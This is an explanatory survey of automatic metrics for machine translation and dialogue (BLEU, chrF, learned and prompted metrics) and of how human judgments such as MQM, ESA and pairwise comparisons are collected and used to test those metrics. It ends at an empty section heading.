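# Learned metrics for judging machine translation and dialogue, and why human evaluation is still required

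## What an automatic metric does, and why word matching was not enough

Machine translation systems turn text in one language into text in another, and dialogue systems write the next reply in a conversation. Developers of both need to know whether a new version writes better than the old one. People can judge this by reading and grading the output, but that takes time, and good readers cost money. An automatic metric is a program that takes a piece of machine-written text and returns a number, which should be close to the grade a person would have given. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell point out in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) that most decisions about a translation system's design, settings and training data rest on such numbers, because human evaluation could not keep up with the pace of development.

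The oldest metrics still in wide use apply a fixed rule, such as counting the words a machine translation shares with a human one. A learned metric uses a trained model instead.

In translation, the source is the text to translate. In dialogue, the conversation so far, called the context, takes its place. The output is the text the system produces. A reference is a trusted translation or reply, usually written by a person, that a metric compares with the output. A segment is one unit of text, a sentence in older test sets and often several sentences in recent ones. Researchers use metrics at the segment level, to score single outputs, and at the system level, to rank whole systems by their scores over a test set. A metric can do well at the system level and badly at the segment level, because its errors on single segments partly cancel out over a thousand segments.

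### Counting words and letters

Researchers at IBM devised BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2001, on the premise that a good machine translation resembles a professional human one. BLEU works on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four it computes a clipped precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_k \min\big(h_k(\text{output}),\, h_k(\text{reference})\big)}{\sum_k h_k(\text{output})}$$

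Here *k* runs over all n-grams of length *n*, and *h* counts how often each one occurs. Taking the minimum clips the match counts. Without it, an output of "the" repeated seven times would have a unigram precision of 7/7 against the reference "the cat is on the mat". The reference contains "the" only twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

Precision alone would still favour very short outputs, because "the cat" matches the same reference perfectly as far as it goes. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output's length *c* and the reference's length *r*:

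$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. BLEU is designed to score a system over a whole test set, so it adds up the counts from all segments before dividing. On a single sentence, one of the four precisions is often zero, which makes their product zero. Software avoids this by smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small fraction.

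Maja Popović introduced the main alternative, chrF, in 2015. It compares sequences of characters, usually one to six letters long, so an output earns partial credit for a different form of the right word. That matters most in heavily inflected languages, as the website Machine Translate explains. Where BLEU uses only precision, chrF combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of the reference's character sequences that the output contains, each averaged over the six lengths:

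$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The usual setting, β = 2, gives recall more weight than precision.

### One sentence, scored by hand

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of translation evaluation in which a system translates the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" as "I don't speak Spanish!" The paper gives this output an illustrative quality score of 25% and corrects it to "We don't speak Italian", which can serve as the reference.

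Leaving punctuation aside, two of the output's four words match ("don't" and "speak"), as does one of its three word pairs. No sequence of three or four words matches, so unsmoothed BLEU is zero. SacreBLEU, the usual software, counts half a match in place of the first zero and a quarter in place of the next, which gives (2/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/4)^(1/4), or about 0.32. A fair translation that uses other words, "None of us speaks Italian", matches on only one word in five and on no word pairs.

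| Output | Matching words | BLEU, smoothed | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I don't speak Spanish | 2 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| None of us speaks Italian | 1 of 5 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Both rules score the wrong translation above the right one. The gap is smaller under chrF because "speaks" and "speak" share five letters. But neither rule measures how much a mismatch changes the meaning. Writing "Spanish" for "Italian" ruins the sentence, while writing "None of us" for "We" does little harm.

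One constructed pair shows only that this can happen. Freitag and colleagues measured how much it matters in practice, using the 22 English–German systems submitted in 2019 to WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. BLEU ranked all 22 in roughly the same order as human raters, with a Kendall correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean the same order for every pair). But the systems ranged from very good to poor, and any sensible metric can separate the best from the worst, so this correlation is less impressive than it looks. Among the seven systems that raters liked best, BLEU's ranking no longer matched theirs. The raters' favourite, from Facebook, had a BLEU score of 43.6, sixth of the seven, and the system with the highest BLEU score (46.0) came fourth with the raters.

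They then asked professional linguists to paraphrase the references as freely as they could without changing the meaning. One source sentence was a headline about church bells in Harlem falling silent as the churches struggle. The ordinary German reference keeps the English order, with the bells first and the reasons after. One paraphrase starts with the churches' problems, and another says the churches are struggling and the bells no longer ring. Human raters found the paraphrased references nearly as accurate as the originals (81.8 versus 85.3 on a 100-point scale). Yet the same Facebook output scored 43.6 against the original references and only 15.1 against the paraphrases.

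The paraphrases also improved the ranking. Facebook's system moved to first place among the seven, and the correlation over all 22 systems rose from 0.72 to 0.79. The matching n-grams help explain why. With the ordinary references, the four-token sequence that Facebook's output matched most often was the German for ", he said." With the paraphrases, the top matches were phrases like "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which carry some of the content.

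Human translators tend to follow the sentence structure of the source, so a system that translates literally matches their translations more often than its quality warrants. In a further test, Freitag and colleagues compared a plain system with one also trained using back-translation, which adds native text in the target language to the training data and makes the output more natural. The second system got higher ratings from people (87.8 against 84.5) but a lower BLEU score with ordinary references (37.9 against 39.4). They wonder whether the field discarded good methods because of scores like these, and the worry seems fair for the years when researchers relied on BLEU for most comparisons.

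### Why dialogue is harder

Unlike a translation, which has to keep the meaning of its source, a reply in conversation can mean many different things and still be good. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two friends discussing their evening, one of whom suggests a movie. In the recorded conversation, the other refuses and wants to do something active. A dialogue model instead accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are fine, even though they mean opposite things, but BLEU gives the model's reply a zero because the two share no words.

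Dialogue researchers had borrowed BLEU from translation, along with METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems, and ROUGE, a family of overlap measures from text summarization. Liu and colleagues tested whether these scores agreed with human judgments. They drew 20 contexts from each of two collections, casual chat on Twitter and technical help from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. They paired every context with five replies: one picked at random from elsewhere in the test set, two found by retrieval systems, one written by a neural network, and one written by a human annotator. The resulting 100 replies per collection were spread fairly evenly from bad to good. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest.

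They also tested metrics built on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. The simplest metric averages the embeddings of the words in a reply and compares that average with the reference's. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human ratings, where 1 means they rank the replies identically and 0 means no relation. BLEU-2 counts only matching single words and word pairs.

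| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

No metric had a statistically significant correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu. On Twitter the best correlation was weak, and it partly reflected punctuation and common function words, which hardly affect whether a reply makes sense. When the researchers removed them, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Only four examples scored above a billionth on BLEU-4, which is meant to count matches of up to four words, so its scores came mostly from smoothing applied to single words and pairs. Length also affected scores. Replies close to the reference in length averaged 0.17 on BLEU-1, which counts only single words, and the others averaged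 0.10, although people rated the two groups about the same.

The embedding metrics could also make one system look clearly better without good evidence that people would prefer its replies. On the Ubuntu data, the embedding average gave one retrieval system 0.65 and a simpler one 0.57, with error margins of 0.003, but the metric had no reliable relation to people's judgments of Ubuntu replies. A narrow error margin means that a metric would give a similar score on similar data, but it doesn't show whether the score measures quality.

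The study was small, and its systems are long obsolete. Liu and colleagues note that a larger test set might have raised the figures for BLEU-3 and BLEU-4, and they used only one reference per context. The near-perfect agreement in the bottom row also slightly overstates how well human judges agree, because each half averages the scores of about a dozen people. Individual volunteers agreed only moderately, with a median kappa (a measure that discounts agreement by chance) of about 0.55. These caveats still can't account for the gap between 0.36 and 0.95, and the movie example suggests why better word matching would not close it either.

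### Learned metrics and shared tasks

Liu and colleagues proposed learning the metric from data. A model could learn to tell human replies from machine replies, or to imitate the ratings people give. They also raised the possibility that learning to judge dialogue might be no easier than learning to hold a conversation, in which case researchers would always need human evaluation.

Learned metrics now fall into three families. A supervised metric is trained on human quality judgments. COMET-22, for example, learned from human ratings of translations in earlier WMT rounds. An unsupervised metric uses a model that has not seen such judgments. BERTScore, for example, uses a language model trained on ordinary text and measures the similarity between the model's internal representations of the output and the reference. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to score an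 output or mark its errors. Microsoft's GEMBA-V2 used GPT-4.1 mini this way at WMT25.

Some metrics in each family are reference-free, meaning they take only the source (or the dialogue context) and the output. In translation this is usually called quality estimation, and it can score a translation at the moment of use, when no human version exists. Metrics with fixed rules are still in use. Lavie and colleagues found chrF near the top at the segment level in 2025, and in the WMT26 figures that Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) reprinted in *Hy-MT3*, chrF is slightly above COMET-22 but well below the best prompted judges.

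Most of the evidence about which metrics work comes from shared tasks. In a shared task, the organisers give every team the same problem and data, collect the answers by a deadline, and score them all in the same way. This makes the results comparable, which they would not be if each group tested on its own data with its own measure.

In dialogue, the main series is DSTC. It began in 2013 as the Dialog State Tracking Challenge, in which systems had to work out what a user wanted at each point in a conversation. The first round used telephone enquiries about bus timetables. SIGDIAL's *Special Sessions* (2014) describes the second round, in which teams developed their systems on labelled conversations and then had one week with an unlabelled test set. Nine teams took part. The organisers gradually widened the range of problems and renamed the series the Dialog System Technology Challenge at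 its sixth edition. The twelfth edition, in 2025, included a track on automatic evaluation. Eleven teams registered for that track and three took part, according to the *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025). WMT25 compared 48 translation metrics, counting the organisers' baselines, so dialogue metrics get far less public testing than translation metrics.

WMT runs two linked contests. In the first, translation systems translate a common test set and people rate the results. In the second, metric teams score the same translations, and the organisers check those scores against the human ratings. For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) released the test data on 23 July and closed submissions on 2 August. The round had 21 language pairs, with a shorter list of eight for teams that lacked the computing power for all of them. Other researchers, whom WMT calls Breakers, had already submitted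 challenge sets, which are test items built to expose a particular weakness of a metric. The metric teams scored these along with the main test data.

Human ratings decide both contests. In 2025 the organisers first ranked the translation systems with automatic metrics, in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), and told participants that the more reliable human ranking would replace this ranking. In July 2026 they dropped English–Korean from the metrics contest because they could not get people to rate the translations.

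## How human judgments of quality are collected

Researchers train supervised metrics on human ratings and test every metric against them, so the form of the ratings limits what a metric can learn. A metric trained on one number per sentence gets no direct information about which words were wrong. If raters saw each sentence on its own, a metric can't learn from their ratings to detect when the translation of a technical term changes halfway through a document.

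The human judgments from past years that WMT offers to metric developers consist of rankings from 2008 to 2015, ratings on a 0 to 100 scale from 2016 on, marked errors from 2020 on and, for 2025, a combination of marked errors and a rating. A developer who trains on all of them therefore mixes several definitions of quality.

### From five-point scales to a slider

In the 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA had people score each translation from 1 to 5 on adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept) and on fluency (how well it read). *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) points out that the labels were vague. For example, a 3 meant "much meaning" for adequacy and "non-native English" for fluency. WMT started with these scales in 2006, and the participating research teams did the rating themselves.

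From 2008, WMT instead asked annotators to rank several translations of the same sentence. This took less effort, and annotators agreed more often. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best translation is good, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 for ten systems to 190 for twenty. Organisers can save work by comparing only some pairs, but then a system that happens to be compared with the strongest ones looks worse than it is. Correcting for this requires a statistical model of each system's ability, whose results are harder to interpret than a plain average.

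Direct assessment (DA) became the official WMT method in 2017. An annotator sees one translation at a time and scores it on a slider from 0 to 100. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), annotators rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning of the source. WMT often showed annotators a reference instead of the source, so they needed to know only one language, and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, could do the work. Showing the reference also brought back, in milder form, BLEU's bias against correct translations that differ from it.

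Some people rate generously and others harshly. To correct for this, WMT standardised each annotator's scores, a step that *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) describes:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

Here *x* is the raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all scores from annotator *a*. Suppose a generous annotator averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and a harsh one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A 90 from the first and a 70 from the second both become +1. A system's score is the average of the standardised scores for its segments. Standardising assumes that annotators saw work of similar quality, since otherwise it also removes real differences in quality.

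The 2018 paper found no significant difference between its system's output and a professional human translation, and took this as evidence of human parity. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questioned the evaluation method, because the studies that had supported crowdsourcing used older and weaker translation systems, and because raters who see isolated sentences can't detect errors that are only apparent in context.

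### Counting errors instead

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) came out of two EU research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. The annotator marks every error in the text and labels its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted MQM for general machine translation. Its main error types are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (such as the format of names and currencies). A major error, meaning a real mistake in translation or grammar, adds 5 points to the score, a minor imperfection adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

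The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. They chose the weight for its effect on rankings, so it does not prove that readers find a major error exactly five times as bad as a minor one.

They then re-annotated the WMT 2020 test sets for English–German (1,418 segments) and Chinese–English (2,000 segments). Each set had ten translations, including three by humans for English–German and two for Chinese–English. Six professional translators per language pair annotated the translations using MQM with the whole document in view, and three of them rated each segment. A separate group of six professionals rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and crowd workers also used that scale. The table shows where some of the translations ranked under each method.

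| Translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German: human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German: human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English–German: OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| English–German: Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Chinese–English: human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English: DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Chinese–English: THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

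Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. In the original WMT ratings, one human translation came last in each language pair. For English–German, it was a paraphrased reference. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. For Chinese–English, the WMT ranking correlated negatively with the MQM ranking.

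The choice of raters seems to have mattered more than the protocol. The two professional columns nearly match, although one group gave scores and the other marked errors. Crowd workers used the same 0 to 6 scale as the professionals who gave scores, but produced quite different rankings. They also hardly distinguished between the translations, with average English–German scores from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 from the professionals. Some of the reordering may be noise, since the WMT figures are based on fewer than one usable rating per segment and different systems had different documents rated.

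On single segments, though, the two professional methods agreed only moderately, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5, which matters for anyone who trains a metric on such data. The study also found that almost all the metrics agreed better with MQM than the WMT ratings did. Researchers who had tested metrics against the WMT ratings had therefore partly measured how well the metrics reproduced the raters' mistakes.

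### Marking errors, then giving a score

MQM is expensive. Experts trained in it can cost twice as much as other translators, and for some languages organisers can't find any. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate that annotating a segment can cost up to about ten times as much with MQM as with DA. Their alternative, ESA, drops the error types. The annotator marks each error as minor or major, then scores the segment from 0 to 100 on a slider with the marks still in view.

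ESA annotators first complete a tutorial that shows them which scores to give to translations of the German "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" (the dog ran outside). The table also lists the MQM penalty for the same errors, which is 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The last column uses WMT's 2026 rule for converting the errors that a metric marks into a score. The rule subtracts 2.5 points from 100 for each minor error and 10 for each major one.

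| Translation | Marked error | MQM penalty | ESA score | WMT26 conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dog ran outside | none | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The dog walked outside | "walked", minor | 1 | 80 | 97.5 |
| The dog stayed inside | "stayed inside", major | 5 | 20 | 90 |
| The walked outside | missing "dog", major | 5 | 5 | 90 |

MQM gives the last two translations the same penalty, while ESA lets the annotator treat one as worse. The tutorial also includes a correct but stilted German sentence, for which annotators should mark no errors but still give a score of about 70. The WMT26 conversion penalizes errors in a four-word sentence very lightly, probably because it was designed for longer segments.

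MQM and ESA also treat length differently. If a segment contains the same translation twice in a row, and that translation has two major errors, the MQM penalty doubles from 10 to 20 although the quality is the same. The ESA score need not change. This difference became important once test sets moved from sentences to paragraphs.

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English–German translations from WMT 2023, twelve by machines and one by a human, using WMT's own expert MQM annotations as the standard. ESA and a new round of MQM each ranked 94.9% of the 78 pairs of translations in the same order as the standard. The median time per segment, averaged over annotators, was 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM. The ranking got worse when scores were computed only from the marked errors, without the slider. The weighting of errors that best matched the slider was 4.8 to 1, close to MQM's 5 to 1.

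The comparison covers one language pair and only 78 pairs of systems, so each disagreement moves the result by 1.3 percentage points. It supports ESA as a cheaper way to rank systems, but gives weaker support for using it to score single segments, where its correlation with the expert MQM scores was only about 0.23 to 0.25.

### Several translations on one screen

An annotator who sees one translation at a time may overlook an error that a second translation would make obvious. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) therefore tested MQM with two translations side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to more outputs and combined it with ESA. In this method, called cESA, the annotator sees several translations of the same document, marks the errors in each, and scores each one separately. Because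 the scores are absolute, a system's result is again a simple average, without the statistical correction that rankings needed.

The new protocol also limits scores to steps of 5 and describes what each range means. A translation scored from 65 to 80, for example, needs light proofreading, and one scored from 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision. In a small test with one translation per screen, these changes lowered the average difference between two annotators' scores from 15.9 to 13.4 points but increased the time per segment from 151 to 167 seconds.

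The main experiment used English–Japanese news, social media posts and videos from WMT 2025. Professional translators rated ten translations, viewing one to four at a time on screen.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Difference between annotators (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 |

Having annotators score three translations at a time worked best, saving 31% of the time compared with scoring one. Annotators were no more consistent with themselves, though. When they scored an item again, their new score differed from their earlier one by 10.5 points with three translations and by 9.7 with one.

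Showing translations together could also bias the scores. A translation's position on the screen made little difference, but a stronger translation on the same screen lowered its score by about half a point on average. That is small compared with the 19 points between the best and worst translation, but about as large as the gap between the top two (83.2 and 82.6), so it is important to mix the systems randomly on each screen.

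The human translation ranked third in this experiment, behind two machine systems. Kocmi and colleagues had criticized direct assessment (DA) for failing to rank the human translation first, but for language pairs like this one, that is no longer a valid test of an evaluation method.

WMT adopted cESA for 2026, with three outputs per screen and the document context visible. The organisers planned for people to judge every system except broken outliers, but to sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation proceeded. This concentrates effort where the ranking is close. It also means strong systems will increasingly share screens with each other, so the half-point effect may not average out completely.

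### How far annotators agree

Kocmi and colleagues measured how well separate groups of annotators agreed on the same translations, and how well annotators agreed with their own earlier judgments when they repeated the work two months later. The table gives the correlations.

| Comparison | Measure | ESA | MQM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different groups | Pearson | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Different groups | Kendall | 0.25 | 0.12 |
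| Same people, two months later | Pearson | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Same people, two months later | Kendall | 0.15 | 0.21 |

All of these are low. ESA does better in three of the four rows, but the MQM comparison between groups is not quite fair because the two groups used different software and saw the translations in different orders. ESA annotators agreed with their own earlier judgments no better than with other annotators' judgments, which suggests that much of the disagreement is chance variation in single judgments rather than a lasting difference in taste. When MQM annotators repeated their work, only 29% of the errors overlapped with one they had marked before, and only 8% also had the same severity and detailed type.

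Annotators also differ in how many errors they mark. On the same translations, WMT's MQM experts marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the MQM professionals hired by Kocmi and colleagues marked 0.53. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA annotations with a more thorough expert procedure called RATE. The RATE annotators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had found only 21% of RATE's. A separate set of ESA annotations included 52% of RATE's errors, so WMT's low figure is partly due to its particular annotators. A metric that marks a real error loses credit if the annotator missed it. In 2026 WMT also introduced a task in which metrics must identify error-free segments, and a missed error can make the official answer wrong.

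System rankings can still be reliable if there are enough ratings. Freitag and colleagues calculated from their MQM data that reaching an expected correlation of 0.9 with the full ranking takes 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. Comparisons are more accurate when every system is rated on the same segments and by the same raters. Using the same raters removes some of the effect of differences in strictness, which were large in this data. The six Chinese–English raters had similar workloads from every system, but their average penalties ranged from 3.50 to 6.27.

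Organisers also plant control items. In DA campaigns, they include deliberately damaged translations and drop workers who don't score them lower. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words, turning one sentence into "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower in 86% of cases, and MQM annotators in 78%. Such checks catch people who aren't paying attention, but they don't test whether an attentive person knows enough to notice a subtle mistranslation.

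Another remedy is to have more than one person annotate each segment. Freitag and colleagues averaged three independent ratings. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), an expert instead reviews and corrects existing marks made by a person or an automatic system. This review improved the annotations even though the annotators were already experts. Starting from automatic marks reduced annotation time by only 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German.

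Agreement between annotators is also useful for judging metrics. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, recommend comparing a metric's agreement with annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other, since the same level of agreement can be good in one subject area and poor in another.

### Rating conversations

In dialogue, researchers first have to decide which qualities to ask about. *USR* (2020), which introduced a dialogue metric, provides an example for single turns. Annotators read 60 conversation contexts from each of two collections, with five or six possible replies to each. They marked whether each reply was understandable and whether it used the facts supplied (yes or no), then rated how natural it was, how interesting it was and how well it fitted the context (1 to 3), and its overall quality (1 to 5). Three people rated every reply. "Interesting"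 needed a strict definition, because some people find football interesting and others don't. The definition makes annotators more consistent, but a metric trained or tested on their ratings then reflects that definition rather than what any particular reader finds interesting.

Ratings of single replies also miss faults that build up, such as repetition or contradiction, which ratings of whole dialogues can include. In a 2018 chatbot competition, people talked with a system and then answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. Such scores depend on how strict the rater is and which system they talked to first, so researchers can't safely compare numbers from different papers. Ji and colleagues (2022) later applied standardised scores to dialogue.

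In *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), an annotator reads two complete conversations side by side, each with one speaker highlighted, and picks the better of the two highlighted speakers instead of giving numerical scores. The researchers then count wins and test whether the difference could be due to chance. They can reuse old conversations to compare a new system with an earlier one, without collecting new chats for both.

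The wording of the question affected how often annotators agreed. Li and colleagues tried 13 questions on pairs where a human speaker should clearly beat a weak chatbot. When asked which speaker was interesting if one had to be interesting and the other boring, 86.7% of annotators gave the same answer, compared with 69.6% when asked which was "more boring to talk to". Each figure comes from about 20 answers about one hand-picked pair of conversations, so small differences between questions mean little. Results from such an easy pair also don't show how often annotators would agree about two good systems. Every annotator's first task was a similar comparison with a known answer, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who got it wrong.

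To save money, researchers can let a chatbot talk to itself and have people judge only the transcripts. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used these self-chats to choose some of the model's settings and reserved conversations with people for the final evaluation. Self-chat is a reasonable filter, but it can't show how a system responds to a human partner who changes the subject or misunderstands.

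Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five protocols on the same kinds of chatbots. In two, workers rated one chatbot at a time, either after each reply or at the end of the conversation. In another, workers chose between replies from two chatbots at every turn, and the chosen reply continued the conversation. In the last two, workers compared whole conversations in which each chatbot talked either with a human or with itself. No protocol was best throughout. Choosing at every turn worked well when the chatbots differed clearly in how well their replies fitted the context, for example because they had different training data. Comparing whole conversations worked better for differences that emerged over several turns, such as the typical length of replies. Rating one chatbot at a time worked well for otherwise similar models with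 a slight difference in quality, such as two sizes of the same model.

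## How a metric is itself tested against human judgments

Meta-evaluation tests a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same translations. In a typical test, *N* systems each translate the same *M* segments, so the metric and the human raters each produce a table of *N* × *M* scores. Researchers then compare either the systems' average scores (the system level) or the scores of single translations (the segment level).

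There are many formulas for this comparison. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) points out that the field has not agreed on one in nearly two decades, and that the choice affects how metrics rank. A bad choice can make a nearly useless metric look good, as happened with WMT's 2019 data.

### Correlation and outlier systems

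WMT first compared metrics using Spearman's correlation, which looks only at ranks. That penalised metrics heavily for swapping two almost equal systems, so in 2014 the organisers switched to Pearson's correlation. If *x* is a system's average metric score and *y* its average human score, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

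The Pearson correlation between metric scores and human scores is 1 if the points, one per system, lie on a rising straight line. Each system contributes the product of its distances from the average metric score and the average human score, so one system far from the rest can largely determine the correlation.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) measured this effect in the 2019 data. The paper calculated how far each system's human score was from the median, relative to the typical distance, and removed systems beyond a cutoff. For English–German, this removed two of the 22 systems.

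| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, a reference-free metric, correctly gave the worst system a low score, but its scores for the remaining 20 systems had no relation to the human ratings. The outliers also hid most of BLEU's disadvantage against ESIM, a trained metric, and YiSi-1, which compares word embeddings.

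An outlier can also lower the correlation. BLEU scored a poor Gujarati–English system inaccurately, and removing that system raised its correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. But the inaccurate score is a real fault of the metric, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

Four systems are too few to give a stable correlation between a metric and human judgments. In the 2019 WMT results, the organisers found that correlations fell towards zero or below in seven of 18 language pairs when they kept only the best four systems, which suggested that metrics fail on strong systems. But Mathur and colleagues found that correlations were erratic over any four neighbouring systems. For German–English, BLEU's scores correlated perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on the top four, although the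 two groups share three systems. The drop among the top four therefore doesn't show that metrics get worse as systems improve.

### Comparing systems two at a time

Developers mostly use a metric to choose between two systems. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore worked with the difference between two systems' scores. They took their data from many human evaluation campaigns, each with two to four systems, and only paired systems from the same campaign. The same metric can have a different scale in each language pair, so a difference of two points may be large in one and small in another. This ruled out a correlation over all the differences. Instead, they used pairwise accuracy (PA), which needs only the direction of each difference:

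$$\text{PA} = \frac{\text{pairs that the metric and the humans order the same way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An outlier system has limited influence on pairwise accuracy, because a huge difference counts no more than a small one. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) also recommends pairwise accuracy, because the measured value is close to what an unlimited test set with noise-free ratings would give. It adds that a metric shouldn't be able to reach 100% on average, since the human ratings contain errors too, and suggests publishing an upper limit. Most language pairs in the WMT25 data had two sets of human ratings, so Lavie and colleagues could compare metrics with human raters by testing one set as if it came from a metric.

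Pairwise accuracy gives a metric full credit or none for each pair, even when the human raters could hardly separate the two systems. It is also coarse, since fourteen systems form 91 pairs and so allow only 92 possible values, and most metrics fall in a narrow part of that range. On the English–German data from WMT 2022, Thompson and colleagues found that 21 metrics had only 11 distinct values, and five of them shared the same value.

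Their alternative, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), also compares how certain the metric and the humans are. It measures certainty with a permutation test. For two systems, a program randomly swaps their scores on each segment, computes the difference between the two averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random differences that are at least as large as the real one. If system *i* leads by 10 points and random swapping produces such a lead 1% of the time, the p-value is 0.01, which means *i* is almost certainly better. A value of 0.99 means *i* is almost certainly worse, and 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable. With *h* for the humans and *m* for the metric,

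$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \big|\,p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

In this constructed example, people rank four systems in the order A, B, C, D, with A and B almost equal. The table gives the p-values for the first system in each pair being better, and the credit each metric earns.

| Pair | Humans | Metric 1 | Credit | Metric 2 | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
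| A, B | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| A, C | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| A, D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B, C | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| B, D | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C, D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Metric 1 puts all four systems in the right order, so its pairwise accuracy is 1.00. Its SPA is only 0.86, because its scores clearly separate A from B, where human scores do not, and don't clearly separate B from C, where human scores do. Metric 2 puts A and B in the wrong order, which lowers its pairwise accuracy to 0.83, but its SPA is 0.98. Ranking Metric 2 higher, as SPA does, seems more sensible here, since its only ordering mistake is on a near-tie.

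On the 2022 English–German data, SPA gave each of the 21 metrics a different value, and 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed significantly, compared with 108 under pairwise accuracy. Its ranking of metrics also changed less when Thompson and colleagues left out some of the translation systems. WMT adopted SPA in 2024.

SPA also has a weakness, because p-values depend on the number of ratings. With ten times as many human ratings, A might turn out to be clearly better than B, as Metric 1 indicated. SPA therefore penalizes a metric for detecting a real difference that the human evaluation was too small to confirm.

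### Ties between single translations

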